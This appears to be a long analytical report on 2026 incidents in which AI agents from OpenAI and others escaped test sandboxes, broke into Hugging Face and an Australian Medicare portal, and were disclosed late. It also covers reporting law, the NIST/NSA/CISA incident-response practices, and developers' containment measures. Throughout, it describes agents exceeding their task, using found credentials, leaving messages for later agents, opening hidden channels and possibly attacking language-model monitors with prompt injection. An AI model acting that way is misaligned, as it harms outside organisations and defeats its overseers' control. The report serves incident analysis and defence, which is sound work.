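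OpenAI's use of the mailbox is easier to defend, because Services Australia had set it up to receive warnings about security flaws, and an outside researcher who found this one would have used it. But OpenAI's own agent had used the flaw to break in, so the company should have told the Signals Directorate as well. Some of the delay was the government's fault. Services Australia took a day and a half to open the message, and nine days passed before the National Cyber Security Coordinator knew.

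The company also had more direct contacts than a public mailbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September. The meeting took place after OpenAI had recorded the breach and probably a few days before it sent the email. Altman may not have known about the breach yet, which would mean the company had no process for telling him that one of its agents had broken into the systems of a government whose deputy prime minister he was about to meet.

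OpenAI dropped most of its defence at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". Asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical people to tell. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said OpenAI had told New South Wales about a newer case within 48 hours.

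Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. This was probably the hearing's most worrying revelation, because he described the break-in as not very sophisticated. It also helps to explain why OpenAI was so much faster with Hugging Face, which had caught the intruder and said so publicly, so OpenAI could not have kept quiet for long. Nobody was looking for the Medicare breach, so OpenAI could take as long as it liked. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, had complained in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that "we're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening".

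OpenAI has not always volunteered the information. It knew about the German wiki but decided not to disclose it because it considered this not a security incident and similar to behaviour it had already reported. Reuters then published the story. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages, only after others had reported it.

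Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Anthropic mainly blamed operational mistakes. A misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left its test machines connected to the internet, although its models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Anthropic called for shared standards for building and securing test environments. At the Sydney hearing, it said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian case like OpenAI's. The size of the search is reassuring, but no one outside the company has repeated it.

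### What did the law require?

Very little of this reporting was clearly compulsory. Most reporting laws put the duty on the organisation that suffers an incident, and these victims often didn't know they had suffered one.

The main US law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It requires covered organisations, in sectors such as energy and health care, to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026.

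Even with the rule in force, the law would fit these cases badly because it was written for victims to report, and a company whose agent breaks into someone else's server is not the victim. OpenAI could arguably count as a victim of its own agents, since they took over part of its research network. If the law had covered OpenAI and the company had treated its 5 July discovery as a serious incident, its report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. It is unclear whether CISA would have recognized the danger in those three days.

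California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers themselves. It gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the Hugging Face incident met that test. The Medicare break-in almost certainly did not, and a report to California would not have reached the Australian government anyway.

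At the time of the hearing, Australia was still considering a mandatory reporting regime for AI-related security incidents. OpenAI said it would welcome one. That was an easy position to take after months of criticism, but Kwon also argued that a legal duty would set clear expectations. OpenAI had been improvising its own standard. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which is voluntary, together with six reports of earlier misbehaviour. None of them covered the Medicare incident, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier.

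The Australian government is also examining whether the break-in was a crime. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but a prosecutor might struggle to show intent. Nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break in, and Marles described the access as unauthorised, "albeit in an unintended way" (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe*, 2026). If the law does require intent, a developer could be safer from prosecution the less it knew about what its agents were doing, which is the wrong incentive.

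In October the US agencies published practices that ask developers to notify the organisations their agents affect, but these are voluntary too.

### Which zero trust basics were missing?

Much of what went wrong at OpenAI was a failure of ordinary security, not something specific to AI. Many of its test agents shared one credential for an internal service, although under zero trust each would have had its own. Tests were also poorly separated, so agents working on unrelated tasks could reach the same service and leave messages for one another there. Although the agents had no direct internet connection, the systems around them had more outgoing access than the tests required. OpenAI writes that least privilege, separation and strong authentication are as important as ever.

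Other developers seem to have had similar gaps. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to security experts, the summer's test environments lacked both proper technical controls and monitoring from outside the model. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and restrain the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read.

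OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alarms in June and again in early July. Under zero trust, an organisation should use what it learns to tighten its policy, but the people on call let the June test continue. Another sensor would not have changed that decision, but a rule that stops the test until someone has explained the alarm might have.

The victims had also neglected some basic security measures. Some of the credentials OpenAI's agents used belonged to Hugging Face users, who had left them exposed on the internet. These credentials still worked when the agents found them, whereas short-lived ones would probably have expired. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the Medicare portal was an old system and that the responsible minister has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government site.

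Better access controls would probably have done more to protect Hugging Face than Medicare. The agents in the hacking test had no reason to be on the internet, so OpenAI could have blocked all outgoing traffic without spoiling the test. Unknown flaws would still have been a risk, since the agents proved good at finding them, but separate credentials and fewer connections would have limited how far each flaw led them. The Medicare agent needed the internet for its research, and the portal was a sensible place to look for figures on health spending. An allowlist of government statistics sites would have let it through. To stop it, OpenAI would have had to tell in real time whether the agent was reading the website or breaking into it.

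## What do US agencies now ask of developers that train and test agents?

On 16 October 2026, after agents had broken into outside organisations that summer, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers that train and test such agents. The agencies treat zero trust as part of the ordinary security that a developer should already have. They apply its main ideas to the sandbox and add advice on noticing, stopping and reporting agents that exceed their task.

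### Who the practices are for

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA particularly had in mind unreleased models with reduced safeguards. This small group of organisations consists of frontier developers and the companies and public bodies that test their models.

The practices "may also apply" to deployers, the organisations that use finished agents. Four days later, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices, though most could adopt only some. For example, a water utility that rents a maintenance agent can limit the agent's access and rehearse shutting it down, but it can't preserve the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) because the developer keeps them.

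Johnson describes the document as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the sandboxes in which developers test models. National Law Review's broader claim, that it is the first government effort to help designers and deployers with the risks of agents, is less accurate because the six agencies had already issued guidance in May.

### What counts as a control incident?

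An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. The rules can be implicit, so an action can count even if the operator did not foresee and forbid it specifically. An incident also counts if it stays within the developer's own network.

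A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

The agencies contrast a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with the established idea of a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's server unprompted. But a control incident need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include an agent that moves machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorisation. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May, described AI as the victim of an incident or as a deceiver working for an attacker or a defender, whereas the October definition is for an agent that works for neither side.

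Three invented cases show how the definitions work. In the first, a developer tests the water utility's maintenance agent in a copy of the utility's mail system. The copy should have no internet connection.

In one run, the agent has to order a pump seal that the simulated catalogue doesn't list. It discovers that a software update service still has an internet connection and uses it to email a real supplier. Nobody told it to do this, and the test's isolation was a control even if the instructions never mentioned outside email. The email is therefore a control incident, whether or not the supplier reads it. A developer could at most argue that one email isn't "significant". Two developers might classify the same email differently, because the agencies ask each developer to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work.

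In another run, the agent reads an invoice containing a hidden instruction from an attacker to send the customer list to an outside address. The agent obeys, using the same update service. The agencies treat the action as instructed because an adversary directed it, so it isn't a control incident. That would be true even if the developer had put real customers on the list, which would make the damage far worse than in the case of the seal.

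The distinction makes sense because the two failures need different repairs. Staff can respond to the prompt injection by looking for the attacker, blocking the address and removing the poisoned invoice. The unprompted email has no attacker behind it, so the developer has to find out why its model went beyond the task. Counting both failures together could make a rise in attacks look like a change in how models behave on their own.

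The distinction is not always clear. If the agent sent the customer list and then deleted its own log, though the hidden text contained no instruction to delete it, the deletion could be a control incident by itself. Messages between agents are harder to classify. In the UK institute's July tests, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents used. Another agent is not the operator and may not be an adversary, so the later agents' actions would seem to count as uninstructed.

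As an example of a near-miss, suppose an update makes the test network's gateway let all traffic through for one night. The agent does its work without contacting anyone, and an engineer finds the fault in the morning. No agent escaped, but one easily could have. A developer that recorded only actual escapes would have no reason to investigate why the update opened the gateway.

When an alarm goes off, staff often won't know which kind of case they have, because a hidden instruction may take days to find. So they have to stop the agent first and classify the event later. The classification mainly affects who receives a report and what the report should explain.

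### Zero trust in the sandbox

The agencies divide the ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Under "prepare" they list measures that a developer needs before it thinks about agents at all, including an inventory of its systems, least privilege, zero-trust controls, credential management and clean copies from which to rebuild. Practice 1, on technical controls, carries several zero trust ideas over to agents:

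| Zero trust idea | What the agencies ask for |
|---|---|
| Give only the access the task needs | Limit each agent to the information, systems and tools that its task requires |
| Put a gate in front of each resource | Send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, with a strict allowlist where possible |
| Permission for one session does not carry over | Use infrastructure once, where possible, and then replace it |
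| Being on the network earns no trust | Restrict messages between agents to the intended channels |
| Assume that an attacker is already inside | Expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" |

With single-use infrastructure, engineers build a fresh machine for each test and delete it afterwards. An agent then can't leave notes or a stolen password on the machine for the next agent, though it may still leave them elsewhere.

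Developers have to be more careful if they expect agents to find a sandbox's weaknesses. Suppose a sandbox has 20 settings and engineers get each one right 99% of the time. All 20 are right with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so about 18% of such sandboxes have a gap. A person testing the sandbox for an afternoon might miss it. If agents find every gap and a developer has ten of these sandboxes, there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) that at least one lets an agent out.

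If each sandbox also has its own gateway, which also fails 1% of the time, an agent escapes only when both are faulty. The chance of an escape from any of the ten sandboxes then drops to about 1.8%. This assumes that the faults are independent, but one engineer who misunderstands the network could get both wrong.

Under Practice 1, developers should also tell agents exactly what the task includes and what is off limits. OpenAI complained that the UK institute had not done this properly for internet use. The agencies also ask developers to look for ways an agent could keep running or return after a test ends, especially by copying the model's weights or running the model where nobody monitors it. Shutting down the test would not stop a copy running on another computer.

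### Testing the controls

The agencies want humans and AI systems to attack the controls before the developer relies on them. But they would allow AI systems to do this only where an action outside the agreed scope "could not result in harm to critical systems". An agent that looks for holes in a sandbox may find one and escape through it. If the sandbox is on the same network as the developer's live services, the test could cause the incident it was meant to prevent. The agencies also list how to run such tests safely near critical systems as future work.

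Johnson reads this advice as a caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other models. The sentence he quotes is about attacking controls, not monitoring, but his reading fits the later practices, in which the agencies ask for human checks and treat AI monitors as something an agent might attack. The caution is also relevant to the heavy reliance on AI monitors that METR's president had described to Congress.

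Under Practice 2, which is about people, developers should run drills and set up a channel through which outsiders can report that an agent has reached them. Developers should also assess the risks before starting a training run, a test or a deployment, and go ahead only if senior leaders are satisfied. One assessment may cover many runs. This makes senior leaders responsible for the decision, but they also have the most to gain from a release.

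The agencies also call for independent outside auditors and evaluators to assess how a developer controls and monitors its agents and detects incidents. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use established security firms. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which also brought in the security company CrowdStrike after the Hugging Face break-in. The scope of an audit matters more than how well known the auditor is. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to review only one week of that incident, which left out the earlier warnings.

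### Watching the agents and their monitors

Practice 3 asks developers to define the boundary and permitted actions of each agent and to watch for anything unexpected. Monitoring should cover four layers:

- the model, including its reasoning and outputs
- the harness, which is the software that runs the model and gives it tools
- the host, which is the machine underneath
- the network

The agencies also suggest "canaries", such as a fake password that no legitimate task requires. If someone uses it, an agent has probably got somewhere it shouldn't be.

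According to Johnson, many researchers at the developers believe that hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have happened over the summer. The range is wide because nobody was monitoring closely enough to count the escapes.

Under Practice 4, developers should deny agents access to monitoring processes and logs, have testers try to fool the monitors, and assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on whatever reads it. Many monitors are language models, so an agent could attack its monitor by putting a prompt injection in its output, though this would not work against a fixed rule that blocks a connection.

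### From shutdown to restart

Under practice 5, developers preserve evidence such as the model's weights and intermediate versions, the test environment, and time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. They also keep a record of actions that the controls refused, which helps investigators examine near-misses. Investigators can't count on reproducing an incident, because the same model may act differently when it gets the same task again. Participants in NIST's May workshop raised this problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

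People should verify the key facts. If AI models help investigate an incident, some should come from outside the family of the model that caused it, presumably because models in the same family may miss the same things.

Prompts and tool records kept as evidence may contain private information. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants saw a conflict between keeping these records for investigators and protecting what they contain. National Law Review recommends that companies reconcile the new advice with their privacy and deletion rules before an incident.

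Practice 6 is to stop the activity. The system should automatically shut down the affected run and pause similar agents. Staff should then cancel the credentials the agent reached, rebuild the environment and remove hidden ways back in. Developers should decide in advance which conditions require a shutdown. These should include a monitor failing or being tampered with, because an operator who continues without a working monitor is trusting the agent to behave.

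Practice 7 sets out the conditions for restarting:

1. Rebuild from versions of the model, software and tool settings that staff have verified.
2. Patch the flaws the agent used, or report them to whoever can.
3. Check that the monitors, logs, allowlists, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work.
4. Show that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them.
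5. Record the decision and the risk that remains, and write a report on what happened.

In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to an internal service, which would probably have been a control incident under the new definition. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests two days after finding out, and agents were soon back on the internet. Practice 7 would have required OpenAI to test the whole containment before restarting them. A replay alone might not have been enough, because it shows only that the old route is closed, and these agents were good at finding new ones.

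The agencies ask for "training-safe recovery" from incidents during training, which should neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect later. Training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, so if an agent solves its task by escaping and the developer keeps the result, the model may learn that escaping works. Punishing the agent whenever a monitor catches it could teach it to avoid the monitor. It isn't obvious how a developer would prove that its recovery had met both requirements.

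### Whom to tell

The last three practices are about reporting. Under practice 8, developers notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including systems it only passed through to reach something else. They also share timelines and transcripts with the people dealing with the damage.

Practice 9 covers reporting to the government. Developers should first meet their legal duties, such as reporting to CISA and law enforcement. They may then tell CAISI and the NSA's centre about control incidents and near-misses. These reports focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because the two centres would learn little about the model from a list of affected servers.

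Practice 10 is to inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, which leaves developers much discretion over whether and when to do so. OpenAI defended its late notice to Australia by saying it had been checking the facts, and another company could say that publishing had not yet been feasible. The voluntary reports go to American bodies. Under practice 8, a foreign government would be told if an agent had reached its systems, but the practices don't list foreign governments as recipients of near-miss reports.

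### Does the document neglect the victims?

An executive of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the document's main audience excludes the organisations that agents reached over the summer, because none of them was training or testing an agent at the time. The executive also objects that practice 6.4 has developers revoke only credentials "under the organization's control", which leaves victims to revoke their own.

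Both points have fairly good replies. A hospital can't install an allowlist in OpenAI's sandbox, and advice to the developer may prevent harm to hundreds of organisations at once. Developers can't cancel another company's passwords without control over its systems, but under practice 8 they warn the company so it can cancel them. Practice 2 also gives victims somewhere to report an agent, which Hugging Face could have used if it had known whose agents they were. For the victim, an intrusion by an agent is still an intrusion, and NIST already has general guidance on those.

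Much of the executive's own advice wouldn't have helped these victims either. The executive tells companies to inventory the agents they have deployed and to put notification duties into their contracts with agent vendors. Services Australia hadn't deployed the agent that broke into its portal, so its inventory wouldn't have listed it. The executive also suggests keeping logs for longer than the usual 90 days and making it easy for a developer to find the right person to warn. Both would help organizations that have no relationship with the developer.

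The criticism is stronger for prompt injection. If an agent gives away its deployer's customer list after reading a poisoned invoice, the deployer has a serious problem that the new category does not cover. Most of the technical controls would still reduce the damage, since an allowlist blocks data sent to an unknown address, whatever made the agent send it. The NSA's announcement seems to use a broader definition, describing control incidents as significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the user's intent". A prompt injection could easily meet that description, while a harmless escape inside the developer's own network might not. The exact definition is in the document itself.

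### The missing identity layer

The four layers in practice 3.2 do not include identity, meaning the accounts, access tokens and permissions through which an agent acts on other systems. The Mitiga executive considers this a serious gap, because identity records are evidence of an agent's actions that the agent does not write. Suppose an agent in a sandbox finds an engineer's access token and uses it to open the company's code repository. The network log may show only an encrypted connection to a familiar service, but the repository's records would show whose token was used and what the agent opened.

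The document as a whole does address identity. The agencies list credential management and zero-trust controls among the basic preparations and ask developers to cancel the credentials an agent reached. They also cite a CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The ten controls listed under practice 1 do not include giving every agent its own identity. Six agencies, including the NSA and CISA, had recommended separate identities in May, and OpenAI's test agents had shared a credential for the service they took over. A developer could implement all ten controls and still be unable to tell from the logs which agent did what.

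NIST is covering agent identity in a separate project, which may be why the October document contains so little about it. Participants in the May workshop also wanted better control over agents' accounts and permissions. They wanted ways to contain an agent by withdrawing its authorisation, because isolating one machine may not stop an agent connected to many services. They warned that identity monitoring can miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour. Identity would therefore have been a useful fifth layer, but not a replacement for the other four.

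### What happens to a developer that ignores the practices?

A developer faces no direct consequence for not following the practices, which the agencies present as voluntary. Several of the practices contain phrases such as "where possible". A developer does not have to say whether it follows them, so outsiders may find out only after an incident.

The agencies say they want flexibility because the field is changing quickly and they expect new technical solutions to "reshape the details". A law that specified one kind of sandbox in detail could be out of date within a year. That is a decent argument against writing specific technology into law, but a much weaker one against requiring a company to notify a victim.

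Frances Green, a lawyer who belongs to a task force of NIST's consortium, argues in National Law Review that the practices will probably become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and used AI reasonably. If an agent damages someone's systems, the victim's lawyer could ask why the developer had no allowlist when three agencies had recommended one. Insurers could ask the same question on their forms, and customers could write the practices into contracts. Her prediction is plausible because voluntary security standards have gained force this way before, but the document is expressly not legal or compliance guidance.

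The prospect of lawsuits could also make developers less candid. Green points out that the agencies do not address legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court, and advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate. That is sensible for the company, but the agencies want developers to share transcripts with victims and explanations with CAISSI, and a lawyer who expects a lawsuit may advise against sending either. Reporting a near miss is especially awkward, because the company would be documenting a weakness that had harmed nobody and that nobody else knew about.

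### Who shaped the practices, and what comes next

The work began before the summer's incidents. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked NIST to partner with the AI and cybersecurity industries on incident response, according to Raunak and Cihon's slides for the May workshop, *AI Incident Management* (2026). More than 400 people took part in the workshop, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Another set of NIST slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), included a section on information sharing at the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint body. Developers' existing practices were therefore part of the discussion before the agencies published anything.

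CAISI then developed the practices with the NSA and CISA, drawing partly on its own experience of testing frontier models. Members of the NIST consortium's Task Group 8, which covers the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, gave feedback. The consortium has included the main developers, but ExecutiveGov's account of NIST's announcement doesn't name the members who commented or describe what they changed, so readers can't tell from it whether a developer asked for, say, the words "where possible". The definition includes vocabulary for harm without an attacker, which Anthropic had requested, but this doesn't prove that the agencies wrote it because of that request.

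NIST published its report on the workshop on 2 November, but MeriTalk's summary of the report describes Task Group 8 and a document much like the October practices as future plans. This makes the chronology unclear, but the report was probably written some time before it was published.

The October document, version 1.0, already addresses the training and evaluation of agentic AI. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST has said that future phases may address the same subjects, but it is unclear what they would add. NIST has more specific plans for SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response. An updated Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST also wants to revise its advice on logs and explore new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. It has set no deadlines for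 any of this work.

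## Do developers apply zero trust to their own systems?

OpenAI and Anthropic say they apply parts of zero trust to their own systems and tightened their controls in 2026. Their earlier controls were weaker than their documents suggested. OpenAI wrote in May that its models ran with restricted outgoing traffic, but in July its agents were on the internet. Outsiders have checked little of what either company says about its defences.

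### Why model weights get the most attention

In their security plans, developers focus most on protecting the model's weights. Anyone who steals a copy can train away the model's safeguards and run it on other computers, where the developer can't monitor it or cut off access.

RAND, an American research institute, dealt with this threat in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It describes five security levels, according to the strongest attacker that a developer's defences would probably stop:

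1. an amateur
2. a professional hacker making an opportunistic attempt
3. a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee
4. a leading state hacking agency in its ordinary operations
5. the most capable states in their top-priority operations

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* falls well short of claiming level 5. The company hopes its present measures will protect the weights against most attackers, but says it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

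Model weights are large, which makes them slower to steal, especially if the developer limits outgoing traffic. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. If the developer caps all outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, the same copy takes more than nine days, which gives staff time to notice.

A cap like this would not have stopped the agents of summer 2026. An agent that emails a stranger or logs in to another company's server may send only a few kilobytes, which fits under any usable limit. RAND's levels measure how well a developer protects its model weights from theft, so a developer could score well on them and still let its own agents get out through a forgotten service.

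### What developers had published before the summer

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set out the company's main controls, partly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI requires more than one person to approve access to an unreleased model's weights, and it logs that access. It also encrypts the weights, screens its staff and watches for unusual behaviour by insiders. Models run in sandboxes that restrict outgoing traffic by default. The framework describes each control in a sentence at most, so readers can't tell how many people may approve access or which outgoing traffic is still allowed.

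The Hugging Face break-in showed that a developer's description of its sandboxes gives little assurance of security. OpenAI's description may have been true, but the agents got out through the systems around the sandboxes, which the framework doesn't mention.

Anthropic published some of its controls in May 2025, when it introduced a stricter security standard called ASL-3. It said that two people had to authorise access to model weights and that it was limiting the flow of outgoing data.

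Google has one of the longest records with zero trust. After a break-in in 2009, it built BeyondCorp, which decides employees' access by user and device instead of by network. Microsoft has also described moving its staff to zero trust. Both accounts mainly cover office work, with little on how the companies confine agents in training. The 2025 safety frameworks of Meta and xAI cover security only briefly. Meta would let only a small number of experts access its most dangerous models, and xAI aims to prevent theft by a motivated non-state attacker.

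### OpenAI's research systems after July

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which runs could resume. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking capabilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The second pause was hard to avoid under OpenAI's own rules, which since April 2025 had required safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as at release (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI, 2025).

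OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the new requirements, including a stronger sandbox for any job that runs code written by a model. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut standing privileges, which are access rights that people or programs hold even when no task needs them. The strictest rules applied to work on Astra and to all cyber work. Many jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI was still improving its collection of security logs.

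Ten days later, OpenAI had put the new requirements in place and restarted the large training run it had held back, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The new controls failed within a month. OpenAI had designed them so that one compromised job or service could not open a way to the internet, but on 20 September a misconfiguration let an agent in training reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI investigated and found other agents that had reached external services. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system had rated some of these cases as less serious than it should have. In others, the agent hadn't found the information it was looking for, and this was taken as a sign that it hadn't reached an external service.

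OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough on its own, and an allowlist for the lookups the agent had used to get out. It also paused training of its most capable models until 1 October.

Since then, OpenAI has trained frontier models without live internet access. Agents practise browsing on stored web pages, and they may communicate only with agents they have permission to contact. These are recognisably zero trust measures, because an agent gets only the access its task needs, and none just for being on the company's network. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI has not explained what would justify restoring internet access.

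Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack the research systems. The models escaped from virtual machines, which are simulated computers that isolate a job from the real computer, and found a hidden way to exchange messages. OpenAI fixed these faults. In a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or that a monitor would notice, and the monitor had graded some cases too low only weeks before.

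Critics often ask why developers didn't disconnect their models from the internet much earlier. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, quoted in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, replied that training runs need many tools and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change test environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, considered cutting whole data centres off from the internet. He said researchers would practically have to work inside them, and he doubted that the benefit justified the burden on a company that did it alone. OpenAI's October measure is less strict, since its researchers can still work from their offices.

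### How quickly can OpenAI stop a run?

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and earning rewards. The guidelines build on **safety cases**, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries also use them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend attacking every service a model could access during training, monitoring agents live, and storing their transcripts where nobody can alter them. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft would be hard.

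*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that OpenAI announced on 9 November. Each research job must register and get its own ID, and any job that uses a model as an agent also needs an approved safety case. Whenever a job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether Control Room allows the job to continue. If someone stops the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the system stores recent approvals for a short time and reuses them instead of requesting a new one each time.

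The design is close to the one in NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*. Control Room is the policy decision point, and the software that runs the model is the gate. If Control Room fails, the gate refuses every request. OpenAI first applied this refusal mode to frontier research and planned to extend it to other work within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

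But Control Room decides only whether a job may go on using a model. Other controls would have to stop an agent in an approved job from opening a particular file or using a password it has found. The job's ordinary software may also keep running after a shutdown, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, so a script that an agent had already started might finish its work.

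The 35 seconds also begin only after someone decides to stop the job. On 20 September the monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run went on for about two and a half hours. Under the rule OpenAI had announced in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert are supposed to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this alert had top priority, they should have stopped the run in well under an hour. A faster switch would have saved little of that delay. The monitor can now trigger a stop through Control Room without waiting for a person, which may help more, though OpenAI hasn't published how often this happens or how many of the alarms are false.

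OpenAI has also replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This test is useful, but the system would be expected to pass because OpenAI built it after studying the same incident. The September case is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what the monitor would need to catch. The monitor noticed that agent quickly, but people took too long to respond.

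The monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it watches.

### Looser limits in daily work

OpenAI confines a model most tightly during training. After the model passes a safety review, employees can use it for their work and may give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that as access widens, the company relies more on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended, and on controls built around the model.

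OpenAI's approach departs furthest from zero trust in giving a model wider access partly because of its past behaviour. OpenAI has a practical reason, since an agent can't fix code it can't see. But past behaviour has been a poor guide. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and monitoring. Anthropic also concedes that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in its summer incidents. OpenAI does monitor all internal use of models with tools, so it isn't relying on alignment alone. It would still be safer to give a newly approved agent access to one code repository than to all of them.

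### Anthropic's engineers and its outside testers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The move was part of a security drive that began in early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. It was the document's most widely reported detail, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents it among the company's responses to the summer's incidents, although the drive began before the summer.

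Anthropic started the drive because its Mythos model had become valuable enough for well-equipped attackers to try to steal, and because its own use of agents had outgrown its access controls. It paused most new product features. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. Fewer people and programs have standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Anthropic also retired shared internal services, the kind of system that OpenAI's agents took over in July.

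The drive did not properly cover evaluations, especially those run by other companies. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that monitors for escape attempts and blocks an action before it happens. Outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to using a sandbox with no internet access by default. They must check the sandbox before each evaluation and keep the keys to the model outside it. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably catch a model that goes beyond its scope.

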